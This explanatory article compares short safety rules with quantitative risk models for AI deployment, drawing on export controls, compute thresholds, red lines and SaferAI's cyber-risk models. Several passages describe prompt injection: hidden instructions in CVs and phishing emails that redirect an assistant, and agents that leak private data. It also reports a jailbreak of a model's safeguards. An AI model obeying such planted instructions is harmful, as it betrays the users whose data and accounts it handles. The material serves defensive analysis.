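# Rules of Thumb and Quantitative Risk Models in AI Deployment Decisions

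## Deployment decisions and two ways to make them

A deployment decision is a choice to release, restrict or withhold an AI system, or to give a running system certain data, tools and permissions. Nearly every such decision involves weighing a benefit against some chance of harm, and there is no settled method for doing this. Some people favour short rules that anyone can remember. Others want numerical estimates of each harm's likelihood and severity. A third group wants limits fixed in advance, with measurements to show whether a system has reached them. Doctors, bank supervisors, nuclear engineers and computer-security specialists had versions of this dispute long before AI companies did.

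### Who decides, and between what

The developer usually decides first, choosing who may use a trained model and under what safeguards. The choice is rarely a plain yes or no. On 9 June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released a single underlying model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Access is still split in the newer versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use the newer Fable, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for the newer Mythos.

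Governments can overrule a developer's deployment decision. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government was responding to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new safeguard.

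Much of the argument in those weeks was about uplift, the increase in an attacker's success, speed or reach from using an AI system. Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique gave attackers almost none. Every model the company tried, including older and weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, so an attacker without access to Fable 5 could have used another model.

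Businesses that use a model make the third kind of decision. Many models now run as agents, which take actions through software tools as well as answering questions. A firm that connects an agent to its customer records or payment system must decide what the agent can read, what it can do, and whether a person checks each action before it happens. There must be far more of these decisions than model releases, and the people making them often have no safety staff to consult. Someone who links an assistant to a personal email account makes the same decision on a small scale.

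### False alarms and misses

Any of these deciders can make two kinds of error. A false alarm blocks something harmless, and a miss lets something harmful through. Reducing one tends to increase the other, as Anthropic's safeguards show. The company runs classifiers, small AI systems that watch an exchange and block the main model's reply if the request looks dangerous. It sets them to trigger on some requests that are probably innocent, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. The new classifier of June 2026 stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

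Moving a given detector's cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A better detector can reduce both, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off. The same trade-off applies to decisions about whole models. Withholding a safe model is a false alarm, and people lose everything they would have done with it. That loss is hard to see and easy to leave out of an assessment. Choosing a method for making deployment decisions therefore also means choosing, often implicitly, how many false alarms to accept for each miss avoided.

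### Rules of thumb and risk models

A rule of thumb, or heuristic, is a short rule for making decisions from a few facts while deliberately ignoring the rest. For example, "Never drive after drinking" leaves out the driver's weight, the length of the trip and the amount of traffic, although all of these affect the danger. Leaving them out lets a person apply the rule without doing a calculation.

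A quantitative risk model is a calculation that breaks a harm into steps, puts a probability or quantity on each, and combines them into an estimate of expected harm. Its usual foundation is a definition from the engineering of nuclear plants and other hazardous systems. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole list of them:

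$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Many engineers use a simpler definition, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives as probability multiplied by consequence. Summed over several scenarios, this is the expected harm $\sum_i p_i x_i$. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition misleading and preferred "probability *and* consequence". For example, a certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected value, but hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick proposed a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, they argued that a full statement of risk needs a family of curves.

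Kaplan and Garrick also addressed an objection to a well-known study of reactor safety. Critics had argued that the list of things that could go wrong is endless, and that the dangerous one may be something nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a final category, "other", and giving it a probability like the rest. They conceded that this looks like a logical trick, but argued that it turns a vague worry into a quantity that people can discuss with evidence, such as the fact that nothing in the "other" category has happened yet.

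Their distinction between hazard and risk is also important for AI. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the chance that the danger causes actual damage. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it in a liner is much less risky than crossing it in a rowboat. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to the test scores that developers publish about their models' capabilities, which measure a hazard. To estimate the risk, in their account, an analyst has to build scenarios that trace the causal steps from the model to an injury, then estimate how likely and how severe each path is. Some of the numbers can come from records or experiments. Where data are lacking, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists.

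### Risk and uncertainty

Whether those numbers mean anything depends partly on whether the decision involves risk or uncertainty, as the economist Knight (1921) defined them in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. In situations of risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, such as an insurer's decades of records on house fires. Under uncertainty nobody knows the distribution, generally because the situation is, in Knight's words, "in a high degree unique" and there is no group of similar cases to count. The first release of a new kind of AI model looks much more like uncertainty than risk, though parts of the problem, such as how often a known attack succeeds, can be counted.

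Knight observed that even under uncertainty, a person facing a one-off choice forms an opinion, expresses it as so many successes in so many trials, and then treats it like any other probability. Kaplan and Garrick made this practice a principle. They used "frequency" for what repeated trials reveal and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which a person can hold about an event that has never occurred. They therefore rejected the complaint that data are too scarce for probabilities. With too few data, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Knight agrees with Kaplan and Garrick that such a number expresses a state of knowledge, but they leave open how much weight a decision should place on it.

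### Accidents and attacks

Deliberate harm can come from an adaptive adversary, an opponent who observes a defence and changes the attack in response, as a burglar who finds the door locked tries the window. Mechanical failures do not adapt in this way. Risk analysts use the term threat modelling for work on scenarios in which someone intends the harm, and Touzet and colleagues include the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists under it. Adaptive adversaries create difficulties for both methods of decision. A record of past attacks used in a quantitative model reflects the defences of the time, and attackers can read a published rule of thumb and plan around it.

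The most important attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an AI system reads to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the outside material as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next from all of it. For example, an AI assistant that scores CVs for a recruiter may read one containing hidden instructions to approve the candidate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly separate. Current language models cannot, and David C thinks there may never be a complete fix for prompt injection. Criminals already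 use the technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes messages analysed by the security company Barracuda. One carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could make the reader's AI assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

### One inbox, two methods

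Suppose a firm wants to give each of its 1,000 employees an AI assistant that reads their inbox and sends email without human approval. A stranger could send an employee an email with hidden instructions for the assistant to collect private correspondence and forward it.

One rule of thumb, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties: untrusted input, sensitive access, and power to act or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three, because strangers can write to the inbox, the inbox is private, and the assistant can send mail. The rule therefore forbids deployment unless a person approves the outgoing messages or the firm removes one of the properties. A second rule gives the same result. David C passes on a suggestion from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling someone's material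 should have only that person's privileges. A stranger may not send mail from an employee's account, so an assistant reading the stranger's email may not either. Applying either rule takes about a minute, and the verdict doesn't depend on whether the firm is a florist or a bank, or on how well the model resists attack.

A risk model needs that last fact, and several others. How many attackers will try each inbox in a year, how often will they succeed, and what does a success cost? For the success rate there are measurements. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers who made 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. The other inputs here are invented. Say that one persistent attacker a year makes 15 attempts on each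 inbox, that a successful attack costs $5,000 on average, and that unsupervised sending saves the firm $200,000 a year in staff time. With Opus 5 the expected loss is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times \$5{,}000 = \$100{,}000$$

and the answer is yes. With Opus 4.8 the expected loss comes to $275,000 and the answer is no. The verdict moves with the evidence, and it also moves with the guesses. An average loss of $15,000 would reverse it for Opus 5 as well, and Barracuda's silence about how common these emails are leaves the number of attackers wide open.

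Even a measured input can be uncertain. The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Using a success rate of zero would make the expected loss zero. But if the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks about one time in twenty.

### Three positions, five questions

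People who favour rules would accept the quick refusal and keep it when a better model came out, while people who favour risk models would calculate the risk and revise their estimate as evidence arrived. Others take a middle position and want thresholds. They might require a person to approve outgoing mail until attackers' measured success rate falls below a stated level, which makes the daily decision as simple as following a rule but still bases it on a measurement.

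Thresholds can be set on capability or on risk. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers required safeguards when a model reaches it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses thresholds of this kind. The company judged that the model had reached CB-1, the level at which it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could stand in for rare experts. It therefore released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability or expected amount of harm that a decision-maker will accept. Touzet and colleagues outline a system based on risk thresholds, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk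 models, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. Developers also publish periodic risk reports, which assess the danger their models pose and explain why they deployed them.

The three positions part on five questions:

- Which method predicts better? A model too simple to fit the pattern makes one kind of error, which statisticians call bias. A model so flexible that it fits the accidents of its sample makes another, variance. Ignoring information could therefore cost accuracy or improve it.
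- Can anyone estimate the chance of a rare disaster, including one that has never happened?
- Do people follow a rule because they can remember it, including when they are busy or when it stands in the way of something they want?
- What happens once capable adversaries learn which rule or which model they are up against?
- How easily can a company bend the method towards the answer it would like, whether by redefining a word in a rule, adjusting an input to a calculation or moving a threshold as a model approaches it?

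## The case for short, memorable rules

A programmer adding a feature, or an employee connecting an assistant to a mailbox, may have ten minutes and no data on attackers. Defenders of short rules think this person should check whether the design contains a combination known to be dangerous and, if it does, change the design without first estimating how likely an attack is. They accept that the check will sometimes stop something harmless. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) puts this view bluntly in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He tells people who connect agents to their own tools that the companies selling the models will not protect them, and that they must avoid the dangerous combination themselves.

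### Two properties out of three

Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, an early rule of this form, limits programmers on the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser to combining at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a programming mistake can corrupt the computer's memory. An attacker who finds such a mistake in, say, the code that displays images can build an image file to exploit it. If that code runs with high privilege, the attacker can do anything the computer's user can.

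The programmer can block the attack by removing any one of the three conditions: writing the code in a memory-safe language, running it in a sandbox (a process with most of its permissions removed), or accepting only files that cryptography shows to come from a trusted company. The rule has a statistical basis, but programmers can apply it without knowing the statistics. Chromium engineers analysed 912 serious security bugs from 2015 onwards and found that around 70% were memory mistakes.

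Willison published a similar rule for agents in June 2025. Willison (2025) recounts in *Chromium Docs* that an acquaintance pointed him to the Chromium rule, which dates from 2019, two months later. His rule concerns a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with all three collect private data and send it out. A single tool can supply all three. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public bug reports, which an attacker might have written, read private code, and publish proposed changes that leaked it.

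Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this flaw, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. That fix is some evidence for the rule because it removes one of the three properties rather than making the model harder to fool.

Meta drew on both predecessors for its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025. Meta intends the rule to hold until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. It also widened Willison's third property, which covers only the channels through which data can leave because his rule is about theft. Meta's version also covers any power to change something, such as placing an order or deleting a file, because a planted instruction can do harm without stealing anything.

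Meta counts the properties within a session, a stretch of work during which the model keeps the same text in view. For an agent that needs all three in one session, the company accepts another reliable check in place of a person's approval. Meta describes three designs for an email assistant that comply:

- The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, so a stranger's instructions never reach it.
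- The assistant has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment, so a successful attack gains nothing of value.
- The assistant reads everything, but sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

Most people would need the design with restricted sending, because they get mail from strangers and want help with it.

### A limit on computation

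Legislators also use a short rule based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

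Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act but not the rules for general-purpose models.

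In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, and requires developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework.

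A compute threshold selects the models that get a closer look, but it does not settle whether a developer may release them. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend its use as an initial filter. Unlike a capability threshold, it depends on the size of the training run, not on any test of the finished model.

### Red lines

Some campaigners want rules with no exceptions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and since signed by more than 300 prominent figures, asks governments to agree on such rules. Its organisers do not endorse a particular list, but their examples include bans on giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons and on developing systems that can replicate themselves without human authorisation. They argue that red lines are feasible because they are the minimum that rival states can agree on.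 The United States and China, for instance, already agree that humans should control nuclear weapons.

The campaign wanted an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, added his support for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). The next day, he told the Security Council that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*).

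A red line can restrict how people use an AI system, such as a ban on using it for mass surveillance, or how the system itself behaves, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, which the system must follow no matter who asks or how cleverly they phrase the request. The wording has to be precise enough to test whether the line has been crossed. Self-replication is fairly easy to identify, but "power-seeking" might include an agent obtaining more computing time for a harmless task.

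Proving that a system will stay behind a red line is harder still. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, acknowledges that developers of many current language models probably cannot do so. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless calls for developers to carry the burden of proof, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A behavioural red line is short to state, but showing compliance may therefore require the probability estimates that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

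### What a rule saves its user

The facts that the other rules need are available early. A designer knows whether an agent will read strangers' mail before the agent exists, but can't measure how often attacks on it succeed until there is an agent to test. Compute is also known in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is an outside study for the European Commission that shares its title and one author with Heim and Koessler's paper. It estimates that a developer can tell, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, that a model will cross the threshold.

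Outsiders can check the facts too. Given a list of an agent's tools and permissions, a customer or auditor can usually reach the same verdict as the developer, though they may argue about which sources count as trusted. For compute, a common approximation is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word fragment) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about

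$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, just under the EU's line. A second estimate comes from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods typically agree, and differ by a factor of two at most. Cloud companies could help confirm the hardware figure without seeing how the model works. Finding a training run that nobody declared is much harder, and the study doubts that comprehensive checks are feasible without new legal powers or international agreements.

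Rules also leave less room for rationalisation. A programmer who wants to ship a feature can easily believe that its code is careful enough. Under Chromium's rule that belief makes no difference, because the security team will generally refuse a feature that combines all three properties, whoever wrote it. The team has some discretion. Chromium names exceptions, such as a text-matching library that has withstood years of testing against hostile input, and acknowledges that some existing code breaks the rule. The networking process on Windows, for example, handles plenty of untrustworthy data in C++ without a sandbox by default. Still, the exceptions are written down with reasons, and a violation is easier to spot than an optimistic input to a risk model, which may look just like a realistic one.

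Another advantage of the two-out-of-three rules is that they do not require probability estimates, so they suit uncertainty in Knight's sense, when probabilities are unknown. A designer needs to know only that an attack is possible and that its consequences would be serious. Some researchers argue separately, on statistical grounds, that ignoring information can improve predictions, but these rules do not depend on that argument.

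### Why stopping 95% of attacks can be a failing grade

The main alternative to removing one of the three properties is to keep them all and filter out the attacks. Vendors sell "guardrail" products for this, often claiming to catch about 95% of attacks. Willison replies that in web application security 95% "is very much a failing grade", because attackers can phrase a malicious instruction in endless ways and keep trying.

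Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, whatever happened to the attempts before it. The chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $0.95^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P_n = 1 - 0.95^n$$

This is about 51% after 14 attempts and 95% after 59. Better filters buy time roughly in proportion to how much they reduce the failure rate:

| Share of attacks stopped | Attempts for at least a 50% chance of success | Attempts for at least a 95% chance |
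|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 59 |
| 99% | 69 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 2,995 |

Since an email costs almost nothing to send, even the bottom row describes an affordable attack.

The assumption that attempts are independent hides a good deal. In some cases it exaggerates the danger. Imagine that one attacker in twenty knows a trick that always beats the filter, and that the others know nothing useful and never learn. The filter stops 95% of attacks on average, but an attacker picked at random has a 5% chance of success after one attempt and still 5% after 59. More generally, if the chance of success $p$ differs between attackers but stays fixed for each of them, then

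$$1 - \mathbb{E}[(1-p)^n] \le 1 - (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^n$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over attackers. The simple formula then gives the highest figure consistent with the average.

However, the formula can be too optimistic because real attackers learn. Someone who sees a message fail can change the next one, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. A message that works once will probably also work on other assistants behind the same filter. The advertised 95% applies to the attacks in the vendor's test, which may be much weaker than a determined opponent's.

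Models have also become harder to fool since Willison wrote. Gray Swan's 2.0% figure for Claude Opus 5 covers 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, each had about a 1 in 740 chance of success, and an attacker would need about 515 attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. That is much better protection than a filter that stops 95% of attacks. But at that rate, an attacker who sent one message to each of a firm's 1,000 inboxes would still have about a 74% chance of at least one success.

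Whether this is a failing grade depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. One may be too many if it involves a password-reset email for a company's bank account, but probably not if it involves a florist's order confirmations. So Willison's argument rests on a judgement about the size of the harm, even though the rule contains no number. Meta's expiry condition leaves a similar gap because the company does not say what failure rate would count as "reliably" refusing prompt injection.

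### Useful products that break the rule

One objection to a limit of two properties is that many valuable agents need three. Chromium's engineers had a similar problem with their own rule. Handling untrustworthy data safely in C++ means starting a separate process, and on Android phones extra processes force other apps and browser tabs to close. The project acknowledged that enforcing the rule was preventing developers from shipping features. It kept the rule and set out to make compliance easier through safer forms of C++ and memory-safe languages. In one case, it replaced a C++ component for reading a common data format with one written in Rust, which removed some of the existing risk in the browser's privileged process.

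Meta offers developers several ways to keep a useful agent within its rule. A travel assistant can search the web and have access to the customer's private details if a person confirms each booking or payment and the assistant opens only links from trusted sources. A coding agent with access to live company systems can work without constant supervision if a filter admits only text from approved authors and people review material it wrongly blocks. Developers can also split a task into sessions so that the agent starts the second without any untrusted text from the first.

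A one-way switch achieves something similar within a single session. The agent first researches on the open internet with no access to private data. It then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A malicious web page may still have planted an instruction, but the agent can no longer send anything out.

These arrangements answer much of the objection, but they make products slower or narrower. Human approval works poorly for an agent that runs in the background all day, and Meta concedes that such agents are hard to fit into the rule. It is researching "oversight agents", AI systems that would approve actions in place of a human. But an automated approver would make some mistakes, and someone would have to decide what error rate is acceptable, which is the question the rule let designers avoid. Human approvers can fail too, and Meta warns that a user may blindly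 click through a warning. Some attacks also succeed against agents that satisfy the rule.

### Compute as an ageing proxy

Compute thresholds face a different objection, which is that training compute may become a worse and worse indicator of danger. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model with comparatively little further training, or by letting it use more compute on each answer. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working as a preventive tool if developers came to rely on low-compute improvements to existing models, though they saw no sign of this in 2025.

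They also worried about the opposite error. As spending on training grows, a fixed threshold catches more models, including older ones no longer near the frontier. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed $10^{25}$ operations at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They advised raising the threshold to $10^{26}$, so that regulators could examine a manageable number of models closely, and reviewing it twice a year. A higher threshold would still miss capable models trained with little compute.

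Regulators reply that they meant compute to be only part of the test. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", sets an initial threshold, and says that regulators should adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks of capability. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a dangerous model below the threshold by designating it individually.

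The reply is reasonable for a filter, but the two corrections are unlikely to work equally well. A company with a harmless model above the threshold has a strong incentive to report it, while a company with a dangerous model below the threshold has much less reason to come forward, so the Commission or its scientific panel may have to find that model themselves. The reply also depends on regulators updating the number. In August 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a revision, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. When enforcement began in August 2026, the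 threshold was still $10^{25}$.

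## The case for quantitative risk models

People can apply a two-out-of-three rule or a compute threshold without estimating how much harm a system will do. Supporters of quantitative risk models see this as the main weakness of such rules. A developer that releases a model is already assuming that the benefits will exceed the harm, and one that adds a safeguard is assuming that it will prevent enough harm to be worth adding. Supporters want developers to state these assumptions as numbers, with reasons, so that other people can find the mistakes in them.

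Capability tests don't supply those numbers because they measure hazard, not risk. A developer that relies on them can add safeguards without knowing how much harm those safeguards prevent. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a six-step method for getting from hazard to risk. They work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

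### From a test score to a loss in dollars

The modeller starts by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. SaferAI graded attackers on a scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). There were 560 possible combinations, which the team cut to nine with help from four cybersecurity experts. The team favoured attacks that were common in the past and that AI seemed likely to help with, and dropped implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

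The second step is to split each scenario into factors. The expected harm in a year, $H$, is

$$H = A \times T \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i\right) \times D$$

where $A$ is the number of attackers, $T$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p_i$ is the chance of succeeding at step $i$ after succeeding at the earlier ones, and $D$ is the average damage from a successful attack. Separating $A$ from $T$ matters because AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. For the steps, SaferAI used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or moving between its machines. A tactic goes into the model only if failing at it would stop the attack.

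An attacker can sometimes achieve a step in more than one way. For example, a gang might try both a phishing email, which has a 30% chance of success, and a software flaw, which has a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the gang's chance of getting in is $1 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.44$.

SaferAI next estimated a baseline for every factor, assuming a world where attackers get no real help from AI. It took its figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press, and most of them cover the two or three years before attackers used AI widely. One expert reviewed each baseline model. To see whether such reviews catch errors, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test covered only one person.

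The fourth step is to pick indicators, which are measurable properties of an AI system that give evidence about the factors. SaferAI used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. In principle, there is better evidence, such as uplift studies, which compare people doing a task with and without AI. But these studies are expensive and each one covers a particular model, whereas anyone can run a benchmark cheaply on the next model.

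SaferAI relies on expert elicitation to estimate a criminal's chance of success from a benchmark score, which doesn't measure that chance directly. The experts consider an AI system that can reliably solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimate each factor for attackers with full access to it. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their reasons as a group and estimate again, a procedure called a Delphi study.

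Finally, the modeller combines the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible annual losses. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would be easier but misleading, because people usually give the value they think most likely, and the product of those values is generally not the average loss.

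### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 40 gangs attack small firms with ransomware, which keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays. AI then makes the gangs somewhat more numerous, faster and more skilful.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 25 | 40 | 1.6 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
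| Chance of gaining an administrator's powers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of encrypting the files and backups | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| Harm per success | $0.5m | $0.5m | 1 |

Without AI, the gangs make 1,000 attempts a year and 3% succeed:

$$40 \times 25 \times (0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.3) \times \$0.5\text{m} = \$15\text{m}$$

With AI, they make 2,400 attempts and 6% succeed:

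$$60 \times 40 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4) \times \$0.5\text{m} = \$72\text{m}$$

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the total rises 4.8-fold. Someone who looked at each change separately could easily think none of them mattered much.

The model also shows how much each factor contributes to the increase. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by $\ln 4.8$. The higher chance of success accounts for 44%, the extra attempts per gang for 30% and the extra gangs for 26%. SaferAI uses the same calculation to find the dominant factor in its own scenarios. Defenders can use the result to decide where to spend money, and researchers can use it to identify which number most needs better evidence.

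Suppose nobody knows how many gangs there will be, and plausible guesses run from 30 to 300. Each gang causes $1.2m of harm a year, so the total runs from $36m to $360m a year. Estimating the other factors carefully cannot narrow that range.

The mean can also differ from the best guess. For quantities with no natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a standard formula for the mean, $(a + 4m + b)/6$, where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest possible values and $m$ is the most likely. If the most likely number of gangs is 60 and the limits are 30 and 300, the mean is 95 gangs and the expected harm is $114m. Using only the best guess of 60 gives $72m because it leaves out the long upper tail.

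Despite this uncertainty, a model can be good enough to rank two safeguards, though it may not show whether either is worth buying. For example, a government might have to choose between helping firms protect their backups, which would halve the gangs' chance of success at the last step, and funding police work that would remove a quarter of the gangs. Protecting backups would prevent twice as much harm whether there are 30 gangs or 300. But if it costs $30m a year, whether it is worth the money depends on the number of gangs, because it would prevent $18m of harm with 30 gangs and $180m with 300.

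### Nine models of cyberattack

SaferAI had the same difficulty with quantities in its own study. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached, nine agreed to take part. These nine made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms by mid-level (OC3) attackers. Each expert had to give estimates and reasons for ten factors at five levels of AI ability, 50 sets in all, and then revise them. A single model could take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills.

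The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no obvious ceiling. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

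For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts. It asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for estimates under each of five professional profiles, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where the two groups could be compared, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compounded, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

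According to the models, the best AI systems of autumn 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts thought AI already helped attackers research victims and write convincing personal messages. In some scenarios the extra harm came mainly from more attackers, and in others from a better chance of success or more damage per attack.

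In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, the estimated harm fell. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even when the best guess rises. At least part of the apparent fall in risk is therefore an artefact of the method. In the worked example, an estimator who raised the best guess from 60 gangs to 65 but narrowed the range to between 50 and 80 would cut the mean from 95 to 65.

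This result casts doubt on the estimates but is a fairly good argument for writing them down. The researchers could trace a strange total back to particular inputs because the model kept the inputs separate. If a panel had declared that AI made state espionage "somewhat less dangerous", a critic would have had no inputs to examine. Supporters call this property auditability, and they think it matters most when a model is new and probably wrong. They point out that nuclear engineers also took decades to refine their methods.

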